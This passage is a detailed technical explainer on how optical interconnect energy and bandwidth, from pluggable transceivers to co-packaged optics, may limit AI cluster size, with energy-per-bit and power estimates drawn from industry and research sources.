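# Will Optical Interconnect Bandwidth and Energy Cap the Size of AI Clusters?

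## How AI clusters are wired, and what a cap would mean

An AI cluster is a large group of accelerators, chips built for AI computation, that work together on one job. Big models need more memory and arithmetic than one chip can supply, so engineers spread each model over many accelerators, which must keep exchanging results. When data arrive late, the accelerators wait. The data travel over both copper wire and optical fibre. Optical links use power, cost money and take up room at the edges of chips and switches, and all three demands tend to grow with the traffic.

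The chipmaker Nvidia and Broadcom, which makes switch chips and optical parts, have both argued that the energy use or bandwidth of optical links will limit the size of clusters. Both also sell a proposed remedy. Other component makers and analysts have joined the debate, and some doubt the claim. Much of the disagreement arises because an accelerator is usually connected to two very different networks, and people are talking about different ones.

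### Two networks

The scale-up network joins a small group of accelerators, called a scale-up domain, so tightly that they can share memory and work almost as one machine. Marvell's *The Evolution of AI Interconnects* explains that the links must be extremely reliable and add as little delay as possible, because software has to treat the group as a single computer. The scale-out network is slower but reaches further. It joins the racks into a cluster using Ethernet or InfiniBand, two standard kinds of data-centre network.

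In Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, each GPU has nine times as much scale-up bandwidth as scale-out bandwidth. Nvidia lists 130 terabytes per second of total bandwidth for NVLink, its scale-up network, counting both directions. That is about 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, or 0.9 terabytes per second in each direction, which equals 7.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). The same GPU gets 0.8 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth. In *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) expect Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, to double the one-way scale-up bandwidth to 14.4 Tb/s per GPU.

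Copper carries all of the NVLink traffic inside that rack, while optical links carry most of the scale-out traffic. For now, claims about "the optics in AI clusters" are therefore mostly about the scale-out network, which has less bandwidth than NVLink.

### The path of a bit

A bit travelling between two accelerators in different racks first goes from the sending accelerator to a nearby network card. There, a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) combines data from many slower parallel wires inside the chip into one fast electrical stream, called a lane. The newest lanes run at about 200 Gb/s. The signal has four voltage levels, so each level represents two bits, and the voltage can change about 100 billion times a second.

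The stream then crosses a circuit board to a cage at the edge of the tray that holds a pluggable transceiver. Patel and colleagues put this stretch at 15 to 30 cm. Along the way, the signal weakens in the chip's package, the copper of the board, the vertical connections between board layers, and the connector. For the equivalent path out of a switch, NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* gives a loss of up to 22 decibels at 200 Gb/s. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold drop in power, so a 22-decibel loss leaves roughly 1/160 of the original power.

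Inside the transceiver, a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up and retimes the degraded signal. A driver circuit then feeds a modulator, which imprints the signal on laser light. The fibre carries the light to a switch, where a second transceiver reverses the process. A photodetector turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens it, another DSP repairs it, and another stretch of circuit board carries it to the switch chip. The chip sends the bit to the output port for its destination, and the process repeats on the next link.

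Each fibre needs a transceiver at each end, so a route through one switch uses two fibres and four transceivers. In a network with two layers of switches, a bit travelling between distant racks may pass up through one switch, across a second and down through a third, using four fibres and eight transceivers. Bigger clusters tend to need more layers, so the number of optics per accelerator can grow with the cluster. Traditional data centres keep the first switch in the server's own rack, close enough to connect with copper. In the AI clusters that NVIDIA describes, that switch is at the end of the row, so even the link from the server to the first switch must be optical.

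On the scale-up network, a bit travels over copper from the GPU's SerDes to an NVLink switch in the same rack, then over more copper to another GPU, without passing through an optical transceiver.

Copper can carry fast signals only over short distances. It absorbs more of a signal the faster the signal changes, and the loss grows with length. A receiver can tolerate only so much loss, so faster links have to be shorter. Patel and colleagues put the maximum length of a copper link at two metres at 200 Gb/s per lane. Laser Focus World's *AI drives optical interconnect adoption for scalable GPU communication*, by two investors in the field, gives one to two metres for cables without added electronics. Retimers, chips that regenerate the signal partway, extend the reach but increase power use and cost.

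Two metres is about the height of a rack, so Nvidia packs each scale-up domain into a single rack. Fibre can span the whole room. In a Broadcom presentation, *An AI Compute ASIC with Optical Attach*, Mehta (2024) sketched a scale-up domain of 512 GPUs along a single row, with optical links 5 to 30 metres long connecting each GPU to every one of 64 switches.

Matching Blackwell's 7.2 Tb/s with ordinary transceivers plugged into the GPUs would take nine 800 Gb/s modules per GPU, or 648 for a rack of 72, not counting the modules at the switch end. Patel and colleagues judge the cost and power use prohibitive. They also say the modules would add unwanted delay, and doubt they would fit on the front of the trays.

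### Where the optics sit

Most proposals for better optics shorten the signal's electrical path, simplify it, or both. The four main arrangements can be ordered from the longest electrical path to the shortest.

| Arrangement | Where light begins | Electrical path from the main chip |
|---|---|---|
| Pluggable transceiver with DSP | Removable module at the front panel | Roughly 15–45 cm |
| Linear pluggable optics (LPO) | Same place, but the module has no DSP | Same as above |
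| Near-packaged optics (NPO) | Separate substrate close to the chip | About 15 cm |
| Co-packaged optics (CPO) | Inside the chip's own package | Millimetres to a few centimetres |

These distances are approximate, and layouts differ from machine to machine. Patel and colleagues give 15 to 30 cm for pluggables, while *Inside optical and the battle for scale*, from Tom's Hardware, gives 18 inches (about 45 cm) and is also the source of the six-inch figure for near-packaged optics. The order of the options by distance is more reliable than the exact figures.

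LPO removes the DSP but keeps the optical parts at the same distance from the host chip, so the chip's SerDes has to drive them directly across the whole board. According to Patel and colleagues, it has not been widely adopted so far. NPO moves the optical engine, which converts between electricity and light, much closer to the chip, but on its own substrate and usually in a socket, so that a technician can still replace it. CPO puts the engine beside the chip. NVIDIA puts the electrical loss in this arrangement at about 4 decibels instead of 22, which leaves around 40% of the signal's power rather than less than 1%. CPO also makes the DSP unnecessary and allows a smaller, weaker SerDes. The laser usually stays outside the package in its own module, since lasers fail more often than the other parts and tolerate heat badly.

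### Energy per bit and bandwidth density

Engineers compare these arrangements by two measures. One is energy per bit, which is power divided by data rate, in picojoules per bit (pJ/bit). At 1 Tb/s, 1 pJ/bit is 1 watt. Patel and colleagues estimate that a common type of 800 Gb/s pluggable transceiver draws 16 to 17 watts, or 20 to 21 pJ/bit. They estimate that the optical engine and laser in one of Nvidia's co-packaged switches draw 4 to 5 watts for the same bandwidth, or 5 to 6 pJ/bit.

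At 20 pJ/bit, Blackwell's 0.8 Tb/s of scale-out traffic uses 16 watts at the GPU's end of the link. Its scale-up traffic is nine times as large, at 7.2 Tb/s, so it would use 144 watts at the GPU's end and about as much again at the switch.

Any figure in pJ/bit depends on which components it includes. Near Margalit of Broadcom estimated in a March 2026 talk that even low-power optics approach 10 pJ/bit once the electrical SerDes is counted (Converge Digest, *Broadcom Outlines Optical Scale-Up Strategy for AI Fabrics, Backs New OCI MSA*). Low energy per bit also does not mean low power. Marc Swinnen of the design-software company Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *CPO Is Extending The Limits Of What's Possible In AI Data Centers* that small heaters have to hold parts of a co-packaged engine at a steady temperature, so its total power is not low. He says it looks efficient because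 so many bits pass through it.

Bandwidth density is data rate divided by space, which may be a length of chip edge, an area of chip, or a stretch of front panel. Chip edge is scarce because signals leaving the package have to pass through it, and the industry calls the usable length "shoreline". Patel and colleagues put today's fastest electrical SerDes at about 0.4 Tb/s per millimetre, or about 13 Tb/s along a 33 mm edge, which is roughly the longest that a single full-size chip offers. Mehta's stated aim for Broadcom's optics was up to 1 Tb/s per millimetre, or up to 33 Tb/s along the same edge. Comparisons need care because some suppliers add incoming and outgoing traffic together, as Mehta did in a roadmap for accelerator optics.

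The example configuration in Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026) fits 32 standard modules of 1.6 Tb/s each, or 51.2 Tb/s in total, on the front panel of one rack unit, a single shelf of the rack. The scale-up traffic of 72 Blackwell GPUs, about 518 Tb/s, would fill the front panels of about ten such shelves, counting only the modules at the GPU end.

### What a cap could mean

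People who say that optics will "cap" AI clusters can mean different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In the most literal sense, a cap would be a physical limit on the number of accelerators that can be connected. Switches have a fixed number of ports, so a given number of switch layers can serve only so many machines. Patel and colleagues calculate that two layers of 128-port switches can connect at most 8,192 GPUs. But an operator who reaches that number can buy switches with more ports, or add a layer and pay for the extra optics. Operators can also link separate data centres, which the industry calls scale-across. There would be a strict physical cap only if none of these steps worked any longer.

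A limited budget for power or money can also cap a cluster's size. Suppose a site has a fixed supply of electricity and the optics take 5% of it. If traffic per accelerator doubles while energy per bit stays the same, the optics' share rises to about 9.5%, and the site can run about 5% fewer accelerators. This overhead grows gradually, with no point at which the cluster stops working, but it could become large enough to decide what people build. Networking can also take a growing share of the cost. Patel and colleagues put it at 15% for a GB300 cluster with three switch layers and 18% for one with four. Conversely, Polina Bayvel, professor of optical communications at University College London, told Tom's Hardware that operators will use any energy they save through optics to run more GPUs.

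The last meaning of a cap is a limit on the size of the scale-up domain, the group of accelerators joined tightly enough to work as one machine. A cluster might grow to a million accelerators and still consist of domains of 72, with a ninefold drop in bandwidth between them. How much this matters depends on the job. Nvidia's current plans show where copper reaches its limit. In the keynote transcript that NVIDIA (2026) published in March, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described copper domains of 72 and 144 GPUs and an optical extension to 576, and said of copper and optics, "We're going to do both." SemiAnalysis, in its account of the same conference, expects the 576-GPU version to use copper inside each of eight racks and optical links between them, at first in small test volumes, with a 1,152-GPU system to follow in the next generation, Feynman. Optical links would remove copper's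 two-metre limit, but if every GPU is to reach every other through a single switch, the number of ports on the switch would still limit the size of the domain.

These meanings overlap in practice. Margalit argued for larger scale-up domains partly because they reduce the switch layers and transceivers needed in the scale-out network, for example when a million accelerators are grouped into a thousand pods of a thousand.

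Shainer (2025), in *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*, presents Nvidia's argument that the power used by pluggable optics constrains large clusters, and that co-packaged optics would serve about three times as many GPUs for the same optical power. Patel and colleagues doubt that this would make much difference to a cluster's total power. They estimate that networking uses only 9% of it and that co-packaged optics would save 2 to 4%.

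On density, the same analysts take the opposite position, arguing that chips are running out of edge space for connections and that faster electrical lanes will not make up for the shortage much longer. The *Optics & Photonics News* article accepts that standard modules are near their density limit on the front panel but disputes that optics must therefore move into the package. It proposes denser pluggable modules instead.

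Margalit said that copper alone will struggle to reach far enough to connect 1,000 or more accelerators in one scale-up network. But his chief executive, Hock Tan, called the move to silicon photonics, the technology behind co-packaged optics, inevitable but "not anytime soon", according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki, because the industry will first get what it can out of copper and then out of pluggable modules.

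## Where the energy in an optical bit goes, and how far it can fall

An 800 Gb/s pluggable transceiver uses 20 to 21 pJ/bit, compared with 5 to 6 pJ/bit in Nvidia's co-packaged switch. In both cases, very little of that energy reaches the far end of the fibre as light. Most of it powers circuits that prepare and repair the signal, or a laser that must emit far more light than the receiver detects.

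A transceiver module both sends and receives, so dividing its power by its one-way bandwidth gives the energy used to send one bit from one module and receive it at another. This figure excludes the SerDes circuits on the host chips at both ends, the fans, and the losses in the power supplies.

### The parts of the bill

The host chip uses energy before the signal reaches the optics, and module wattages don't include it. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, attribute about 0.25 pJ/bit to serialising the data and another 0.25 to the four-level encoding. Correcting for the distortion that copper adds takes from 0.5 to more than 4 pJ/bit, depending on the path. In total, reaching a pluggable module at the edge of the board takes about 3.5 pJ/bit at 200 Gb/s per lane.

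The DSP uses more power than any other component in the module. Patel and colleagues budget 6 to 7 W for it at 800 Gb/s, or 7.5 to 9 pJ/bit. That leaves about 10 W, or 12 pJ/bit, for the lasers, modulator drivers, receiver amplifiers, and the module's own control and voltage conversion.

Researchers have built some of these parts to use much less energy. Kawahara, Tsuchizawa and colleagues (2025), in *High-efficiency compact optical transmitter*, combined a modulator and driver that together draw 50 milliwatts, or 0.78 pJ/bit. Conventional silicon transmitters draw on the order of a watt. For receivers, *A 0.08 pJ/bit 56 GBaud Monolithic Optical Receiver Front End* (2026) presents an amplifier design that uses 0.08 pJ/bit. The other designs it compares use from 0.09 to about 12 pJ/bit, though some of those totals include equalisation, the filtering that undoes distortion.

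The modulator uses only a small share of an optical transmitter's energy. *400-Gbps/λ Ultrafast Silicon Microring Modulator for Scalable Optical Compute Interconnects* (2025) calculates that its modulator uses 0.8 to 16 femtojoules per bit (1,000 femtojoules make a picojoule). Adding the laser and an optical amplifier raises the estimate to between 0.78 and 1.96 picojoules per bit for the whole transmitter, roughly 50 times as much or more. A record for one component is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a whole link will use.

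A receiver uses energy to work out from the data when each bit begins, which is called clock and data recovery. *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms Enabling Energy-Efficient Scalable Architectures* (Samanta, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists 1.9 pJ/bit for this task in a table of representative circuits, compared with 0.02 pJ/bit for error correction and 0.05 pJ/bit for a simple equaliser.

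### What LPO and CPO take away, and what they add

Kohli and Teissier's comparison is more useful than most because it includes the host SerDes. They both work for Coherent, which makes the surface-emitting lasers they favour, but the figures below are for rival technologies already in use.

| Link at 200 Gb/s per lane | Host SerDes (pJ/bit) | Optics and any DSP (pJ/bit) | Total (pJ/bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
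| Passive copper, about 1 m | 5 | none | 5 |
| Pluggable with DSP | 3.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| LPO | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| CPO (Nvidia, Broadcom) | about 1.3 | 6.7 | about 8 |

LPO halves the module's energy, but the host SerDes uses more, so the net saving is 3.5 pJ/bit rather than 5. CPO saves energy in both the DSP and the SerDes because its electrical path loses so little of the signal. As a rough guide to how energy rises with loss, Samanta and colleagues give a figure of 27 fJ/bit per decibel corrected for one common type of equaliser. At NVIDIA's figures for electrical loss, that equaliser would use about 0.6 pJ/bit with a pluggable (22 dB) and 0.1 pJ/bit with co-packaged optics (4 dB).

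CPO also adds things. The external laser brings extra connectors that waste light, and the usual micro-ring modulators need heaters and control circuits.

Where copper can reach, it uses less energy than any optical link in the table. Replacing the copper in a scale-up network with today's CPO would raise the energy per bit from about 5 to about 8 pJ, so the reasons to do it have to be reach and bandwidth density. The energy argument for CPO applies to scale-out links, where the alternative is a pluggable.

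The table probably understates that advantage. At 10 pJ/bit, an 800 Gb/s module would draw 8 W, half of what Patel and colleagues report. The lower figure may include traffic in both directions, since 16 W divided by 1.6 Tb/s is 10 pJ/bit, or it may be for newer or shorter-range modules. The CPO figure does match a one-way count, because Meta measured about 5.4 W per 800 Gb/s on a Broadcom switch, or 6.75 pJ/bit. If the pluggable is also counted one way, at 20 pJ/bit, the totals become roughly 24 pJ/bit for the pluggable and 8 pJ/bit for CPO, a threefold saving.

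How much energy CPO saves also depends on which SerDes the chip's designers choose. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) puts CPO at 12 pJ/bit, barely below LPO at 13, because it assumes that the host keeps the same long-reach SerDes, at 5 pJ/bit, that it would use to drive a pluggable. Its figure for the co-packaged optics themselves, 4.7 pJ/bit for the engine plus 2.3 for the laser, is close to Kohli and Teissier's. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia and Broadcom plan to keep conventional SerDes, partly so that one chip design can serve both copper and optical products. Switching to a short-reach SerDes would achieve the full saving but give up that flexibility.

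The same paper models a more radical arrangement, in which the accelerator sits on top of Passage, an optical interposer (a base layer that carries light between chips) from the start-up Lightmatter. The paper estimates a total of 4.3 pJ/bit: 2 for a simpler SerDes, 1.2 for the photonic circuits and 1.1 for the laser. A GPU sending 32 Tb/s would then need about 138 W for its links instead of 384 W. The total is a projection from component figures, and the SerDes figure is double an estimate for a different design.

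### Why the laser has to be so bright

Light leaks out at every joint between the laser and the detector. Engineers track these losses with a budget in decibels, where a loss of 3 decibels halves the power. The budget starts from the power the detector needs and works back to the laser.

*Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (Miller, 2016) describes a 25 Gb/s receiver that operates on 1.3 fJ of light per bit. If a modern 200 Gb/s lane could operate on 1 fJ per bit, its detector would need to receive 0.2 milliwatts (mW) of light. The 1 fJ assumption is optimistic, since a signal with four levels needs more light than one with two.

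The table below shows how much optical power must be sent for 0.2 mW to arrive. Samanta and colleagues assume a loss of 3 decibels each time light passes between fibre and chip, and 1 decibel per centimetre of on-chip waveguide. Patel and colleagues put the loss in silicon modulators at 3 to 5 decibels. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a loss of 4 to 6 decibels for the connectors and fibre in standard scale-out links.

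| Step, from laser to detector | Loss | Power left in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| Light arriving at the engine | | 25 mW |
| Fibre into the photonic chip | 3 dB | 12.6 mW |
| One centimetre of waveguide | 1 dB | 10 mW |
| Modulator's own loss | 4 dB | 4 mW |
| Dimming the light to encode data | 3 dB | 2 mW |
| Chip back into fibre | 3 dB | 1 mW |
| Connectors and fibre between racks | 4 dB | 0.4 mW |
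| Fibre into the receiving chip | 3 dB | 0.2 mW |

The losses add up to 21 decibels, so the detector receives less than 1% of the light. A laser that feeds four lanes has to deliver 100 mW to the engine, before any allowance for the connectors on the laser module or for ageing. Patel and colleagues put the required output of each external laser at 24.5 dBm, or about 280 mW.

Four lanes at 200 Gb/s share the 280 mW, which gives each bit 0.35 pJ of light. Lasers also waste most of their electricity. The micro-ring paper assumes 18% efficiency, and Samanta and colleagues assume 30%, so the lasers use between 1.2 and 2 pJ of electricity per bit, more than a thousand times the 1 fJ detected. That fits reasonably well with the 2.3 pJ/bit in the Lightmatter comparison.

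Cooling the lasers takes additional power. According to Patel and colleagues, the lasers and their thermo-electric coolers together account for about 70% of the power of an external laser module, and bright lasers run hotter and degrade faster. Because losses multiply, a modest improvement in the optics that recovers 3 decibels anywhere along the path would halve the light the laser has to emit.

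### Three ways to modulate light

The choice of modulator affects the loss budget, the driver and the need for heaters. Silicon is an awkward material for modulators because adding or removing electric charge changes its refractive index (how much it slows light) only slightly. Miller estimates that, for building a device, this effect is about a thousand times weaker than the best alternative, which changes how strongly a material absorbs light.

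A Mach–Zehnder modulator compensates for this weakness with length. It splits the light between two arms, slightly slows the light in one, and recombines the two so that they reinforce or cancel each other. A micro-ring modulator sends the light around a tiny loop many times, so the effect of a small change in index builds up, but only for a narrow band of wavelengths around the ring's resonance. An electro-absorption modulator uses a voltage to make its material absorb more of the light passing through, rather than relying on interference.

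| Modulator | Area | Energy to switch | Sensitivity to heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Mach–Zehnder | About 12,000 µm² | A few pJ/bit in simple designs | Low |
| Silicon micro-ring | 25–225 µm² | Below 0.1 pJ/bit | Very high |
| Germanium-silicon electro-absorption | About 250 µm² | Low; a few fJ/bit in related quantum-well devices | Tolerates a sudden shift of up to 35 °C |

The areas come from Patel and colleagues, who add that the differences look smaller once the drivers and control circuits are included. The energies come from Miller and from Huang and colleagues. Miller's lowest figures for electro-absorption are for devices with quantum wells, which are very thin semiconductor layers. He describes the effect as somewhat weaker in bulk material.

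Rings dominate current co-packaged designs because they are small, use little energy and combine easily with wavelength-division multiplexing, since each ring can handle one colour of light on a shared waveguide. But they are sensitive to temperature. Huang and colleagues note that a silicon ring's resonance shifts by 80 picometres per degree, and that the industry specification for co-packaged engines covers 15 to 85 °C. Over that range the resonance would shift by 5.6 nanometres, while the kind of ring they compare responds over only about 0.35 nanometres at 1,310 nanometres, the wavelength that data-centre optics typically use. Patel and colleagues estimate that a two-degree change is enough to ruin the signal.

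So every ring needs a heater and a control loop to keep it on its wavelength. Because the heater can only warm the ring, it draws the most power when its surroundings are cool. The heater's energy per bit falls as the ring's data rate rises. For example, a 10 mW heater would add 0.05 pJ/bit to a 200 Gb/s lane but 1 pJ/bit to a 10 Gb/s lane.

Electro-absorption modulators avoid much of this problem, and the start-up Celestial AI has chosen them for an optical layer directly beneath a hot processor. Patel and colleagues list the drawbacks: an optical loss of 4 to 5 decibels, doubts about reliability, and a natural operating wavelength near 1,550 nanometres, which makes the modulators hard to combine with standard data-centre parts.

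### Going slower to save energy

Most optical links, like copper ones, send data down a few lanes, each as fast as possible. The "wide and slow" alternative uses hundreds or thousands of lanes, each running at a few gigabits to a few tens of gigabits per second. Lower speeds distort the signal less, so the link needs no DSP. The signal can also return to two levels, which a receiver can tell apart with less light. Kohli and Teissier estimate that this change alone saves around 0.5 pJ/bit in the SerDes. If the lanes are slow enough to run near the speed of the wires inside the chip, the serialising circuits can be removed too.

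Slowing each lane down saves energy only up to a point. Some of the power a lane uses does not fall with the data rate, such as the power for the heaters just described or for the minimum current that a laser needs to start working. A slower lane carries fewer bits per second, so this fixed power adds more energy to each bit.

Vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers (VCSELs) and micro-LEDs suit the approach because engineers can make them in dense arrays and switch each emitter directly, without a separate modulator or external laser. VCSELs shine upwards from the surface of a chip and have been standard in short-range transceivers for 25 years. Micro-LEDs are microscopic versions of the light-emitting diodes in displays.

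The best results for both come from demonstrations. Kohli and Teissier report that Microsoft built a pluggable micro-LED link that used 3.6 pJ/bit, or 6.6 to 7 pJ/bit with the SerDes. The start-up Avicena reached 1 pJ/bit at 3.3 Gb/s per lane, but that figure covers only the optical engine, without a length of fibre between sender and receiver. The missing fibre matters because the plastic bundles that micro-LED links use lose half the light in five metres, and the LEDs' broad spectrum limits lanes to 1.6 Gb/s over 30 metres. The LEDs also turn only about 1.2% of their electricity into light, compared with more than 20% for VCSELs.

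VCSEL prototypes have reached 0.9 pJ/bit for a co-packaged engine, although that result came from a fast lane, with four levels at 108 Gb/s, and the wide-and-slow argument favors slow ones. At about 64 Gb/s with two levels, the measured energy was higher, at 1.54 pJ/bit, because the driver chip was designed for four-level signals. Kohli and Teissier's figure of 0.75 pJ/bit for a complete link of 32 Gb/s lanes is an estimate that assumes a purpose-built chip. Coherent's *Wide-and-Slow VCSEL Co-Packaged Optics* (2026) likewise says only that the design could potentially use less than 1 pJ/bit.

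Links built with silicon rings can also use many slow lanes, with many colours in each fibre. Ayar Labs offers an optical tile of this type that uses less than 5 pJ/bit in total, according to Kohli and Teissier. They also cite an academic engine that used 0.3 pJ/bit at 10 Gb/s per lane, and think a complete link of that kind could use 0.5 to 0.6 pJ/bit. The link would need an external laser that produces a great many precisely spaced colours.

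Slower lanes mean that a link needs more of them. Carrying Blackwell's 7.2 Tb/s of scale-up traffic would take 225 lanes in each direction at 32 Gb/s, or 4,500 at 1.6 Gb/s. *Reconfigurable Free-Space Optical Interconnects* (2026) argues that links with one channel per fibre, at less than 10 Gb/s, run out of room for fibres at a total of 1 to 5 Tb/s. Reaching 100 Tb/s at that speed would take more than 10,000 channels. The paper proposes replacing the fibres with beams steered through open space by arrays of tiny mirrors. VCSEL designs rely on the more conventional solution, fibres with many cores.

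A shipped link at about 1 pJ/bit, including SerDes, would use one-eighth the energy of today's CPO and less than copper. So far, sub-picojoule figures have been measured only for optical engines, and the sub-picojoule totals for whole links are calculated.

### The physical floor

A receiver needs enough photons to tell a bright pulse from a dark one. Miller gives a minimum of 20 to 100 photons per bit, depending on the error rate and the statistical assumptions. At a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometres, each photon carries 0.128 attojoules (an attojoule is a thousandth of a femtojoule), so the minimum energy is about 3 to 13 attojoules per bit. Today's CPO, at 8 pJ/bit, uses roughly a million times as much.

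No one expects to build a link at that floor. Miller's more practical limit comes from capacitance, the charge needed to raise the voltage of a wire or component by one volt. An electrical wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, almost regardless of its thickness, and a simple signal has to charge the wire to be detected. Sending random data through a capacitance *C* at a voltage *V* dissipates an average of ¼*CV*² per bit, or about 0.3 pJ for one centimetre of wire at 0.8 volts.

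In an optical link, the light has to charge only the photodetector and the input of the transistor behind it, not the line. Each absorbed photon releases about one electron, and the resulting voltage is the charge divided by the capacitance. Miller considers a detector one micrometre across, placed so close to its transistor that the total capacitance is 0.3 femtofarads. A 0.2 femtojoule pulse would then produce about 0.8 volts, enough to switch a logic gate without an amplifier.

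Real receivers fall far short because their detectors and connections are larger. In the 25 Gb/s receiver from the loss budget, the total capacitance is about 30 femtofarads, a hundred times as much. The same light therefore produces less than 9 millivolts, which the circuit must amplify 50 to 100 times. This amplification uses 170 fJ/bit, over a hundred times the energy of the light detected. Shrinking the detector would save most of that energy, but it requires building the detector and the electronics as practically one piece.

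The argument is also a reason not to use ordinary LEDs. They scatter light in many directions, and a detector small enough to do without an amplifier can collect only one narrow beam. A larger detector would catch more of the light but have more capacitance. Miller thinks LEDs would be attractive again if they were small enough to emit mainly into a single beam.

Better optical devices alone would not bring a link near the floor, because its electronics also use energy. Miller cites a design in which serialising, coding and timing circuits used about 2 pJ/bit. A logic gate uses at least a few femtojoules each time it handles a bit, and these circuits handle each bit several times. Miller proposes taking the wide-and-slow approach further, with thousands of light beams running at the chip's own clock speed of about 2 gigahertz, so that nothing needs serialising. Timing would also become simpler,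 because the delay through ten metres of fibre varies by only about 30 picoseconds over a 100-degree temperature range, a small fraction of the 500-picosecond clock cycle.

Miller's target, with all of this in place, is about 10 fJ/bit for links from one centimetre to ten metres long. He calls his goals "aggressive and even radical". Reaching the target would also require a much more efficient optical path, because with 21 decibels of loss and a 30% efficient laser, even 0.2 fJ at the detector would require about 84 fJ of electricity.

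Modulators have come closer to Miller's earlier targets than complete links have. In 2009, he set a target of about 10 fJ/bit for the modulator or laser alone, which laboratory modulators have since met. His 2010 talk abstract, *Physical Requirements and Opportunities for Dense Optical Interconnects to Chips*, suggested that research should aim for complete links in the range of 100 fJ/bit. Current co-packaged products use about 80 times that. Most of the excess goes to electronics and lost light, so energy per bit can fall a long way before it reaches physical limits.

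### How fast products have improved

Doubling the speed of a pluggable link has barely made its electronics more efficient. Patel and colleagues budget 12 to 14 W for the DSP in a 1.6 Tb/s module, exactly double their figure for 800 Gb/s, so its energy per bit stays the same. The host SerDes also appears to use about the same energy per bit at higher speed. The Lightmatter comparison cites 4.5 to 6 pJ/bit for existing long-reach circuits at about 100 Gb/s per lane and assumes 5 pJ/bit at twice that speed.

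Moving from pluggables to CPO cuts the energy of the optics by a factor of three or more. After that, further savings will have to come from brighter and more efficient lasers, lower losses, shorter-reach SerDes or slower lanes.

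## How much of a cluster's power the optics take

Co-packaged optics use about a third as much energy per bit as pluggable transceivers. The power this frees depends on how many bits the links carry and how much power everything else in the cluster draws. It differs greatly between the scale-out and scale-up networks.

### Optical power per accelerator

Suppose every accelerator can send data at its full rate, *B*, to any other accelerator in the cluster. The links from the accelerators to the first layer of switches need a capacity of *B* per accelerator. The links from the first layer to the second need the same capacity, because in the worst case all the traffic has to pass through the second layer, and the same is true for every layer above. A network with *L* layers of switches therefore has *L* sets of links, each with a capacity of *B* per accelerator.

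Every link has an optical module at both ends, so if the modules use an energy per bit of *e*, the optical power per accelerator is

*P* = 2 × *L* × *e* × *B*

With *e* in pJ/bit and *B* in Tb/s, *P* is in watts. A GB300 GPU has 0.8 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth, so with pluggables at 20 pJ/bit, each layer adds 32 W per GPU. Two layers need 64 W, three need 96 W and four need 128 W.

The formula gives four modules per accelerator for a two-layer network. A bit crossing that network passes through eight modules but uses only the sending or receiving half of each, which is equivalent to four whole modules.

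The result is an upper estimate because operators can save money by giving the upper layers less bandwidth than the lower ones (oversubscription), and can use copper for some short links. The formula leaves out the switch chips, network cards and cooling.

Optical power per GPU rises only when the network needs another layer of switches. An extra layer of 144-port switches multiplies the largest possible cluster by 72 but adds only 32 W per GPU. A cluster with ten times the GPUs therefore needs roughly ten times the optical power, and the share of its power that goes to optics changes little.

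### Three published sums

The best-known figure comes from Jensen Huang's speech at Nvidia's 2025 conference, transcribed by Rev as *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. He describes a pluggable transceiver that draws 30 W and costs $1,000. He says that at around 250,000 GPUs the network needs another layer of switches, and every GPU then needs six transceivers, which add 180 W and $6,000. For a million GPUs, the transceivers would draw 180 MW. Huang complained that they "didn't do any math" and said the lost power would limit his customers' revenue.

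The formula gives six transceivers per GPU for three layers. Huang's calculation uses 30 W for a 1.6 Tb/s module, or about 19 pJ/bit, so it assumes twice the scale-out bandwidth of a GB300. At 0.8 Tb/s and 20 pJ/bit, the transceivers for a million GPUs would need 96 MW.

Huang did not compare the 180 MW with the GPUs' own power draw. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching for Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of 220 kW for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, or about 3.1 kW per GPU. A million such GPUs would draw about 3,100 MW, so the transceivers' 180 MW would add about 6%.

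Nvidia's other example has 400,000 GPUs and 2.4 million transceivers, again six per GPU, but news outlets gave different figures for the transceivers' power. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* (2025) gives 40 MW, including 24 MW for the lasers. Optics and Photonics News' *NVIDIA Looks to Co-Packaged Optics for AI "Factories"* (2025) gives up to 24 MW for the same number of transceivers and does not mention 40 MW.

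The 40 MW figure is the total for the transceivers, because it works out to 16.7 W per module, in line with the 16 to 17 W of an 800 Gb/s pluggable. Shainer also gives 40 MW for transceiver power. The 24 MW figure works out to only 10 W per module, which is too little for a complete module with a DSP.

The 24 MW may not be for lasers alone. In Nvidia's breakdown of a 1.6 Tb/s module, the DSP takes 20 W and the laser 10 W. Lasers in 800 Gb/s modules should need about half as much, or 12 MW across the cluster. But everything except the DSP in an 800 Gb/s module uses about 10 W in total. Either Nvidia combined figures for two speeds, or "lasers" here means everything except the DSP.

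Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GB300 GPUs on a three-layer network would draw 435 MW, including 17 MW for optical transceivers.

| Example | Bandwidth per GPU | Formula, three layers | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 1 million GPUs | 1.6 Tb/s | 180 W per GPU | 180 W |
| Nvidia, 400,000 GPUs | 0.8 Tb/s | 96–101 W | 100 W |
| Patel and colleagues, 200,000 GPUs | 0.8 Tb/s | 96–101 W | 85 W |

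The 85 W also covers transceivers in the front-end network, which connects the servers to storage and users. The scale-out network's share is a little over 70 W per GPU, about a quarter less than the formula gives. Six modules averaging 12 W each would draw that much, as would fewer modules at 16 W each.

### The share of the whole cluster

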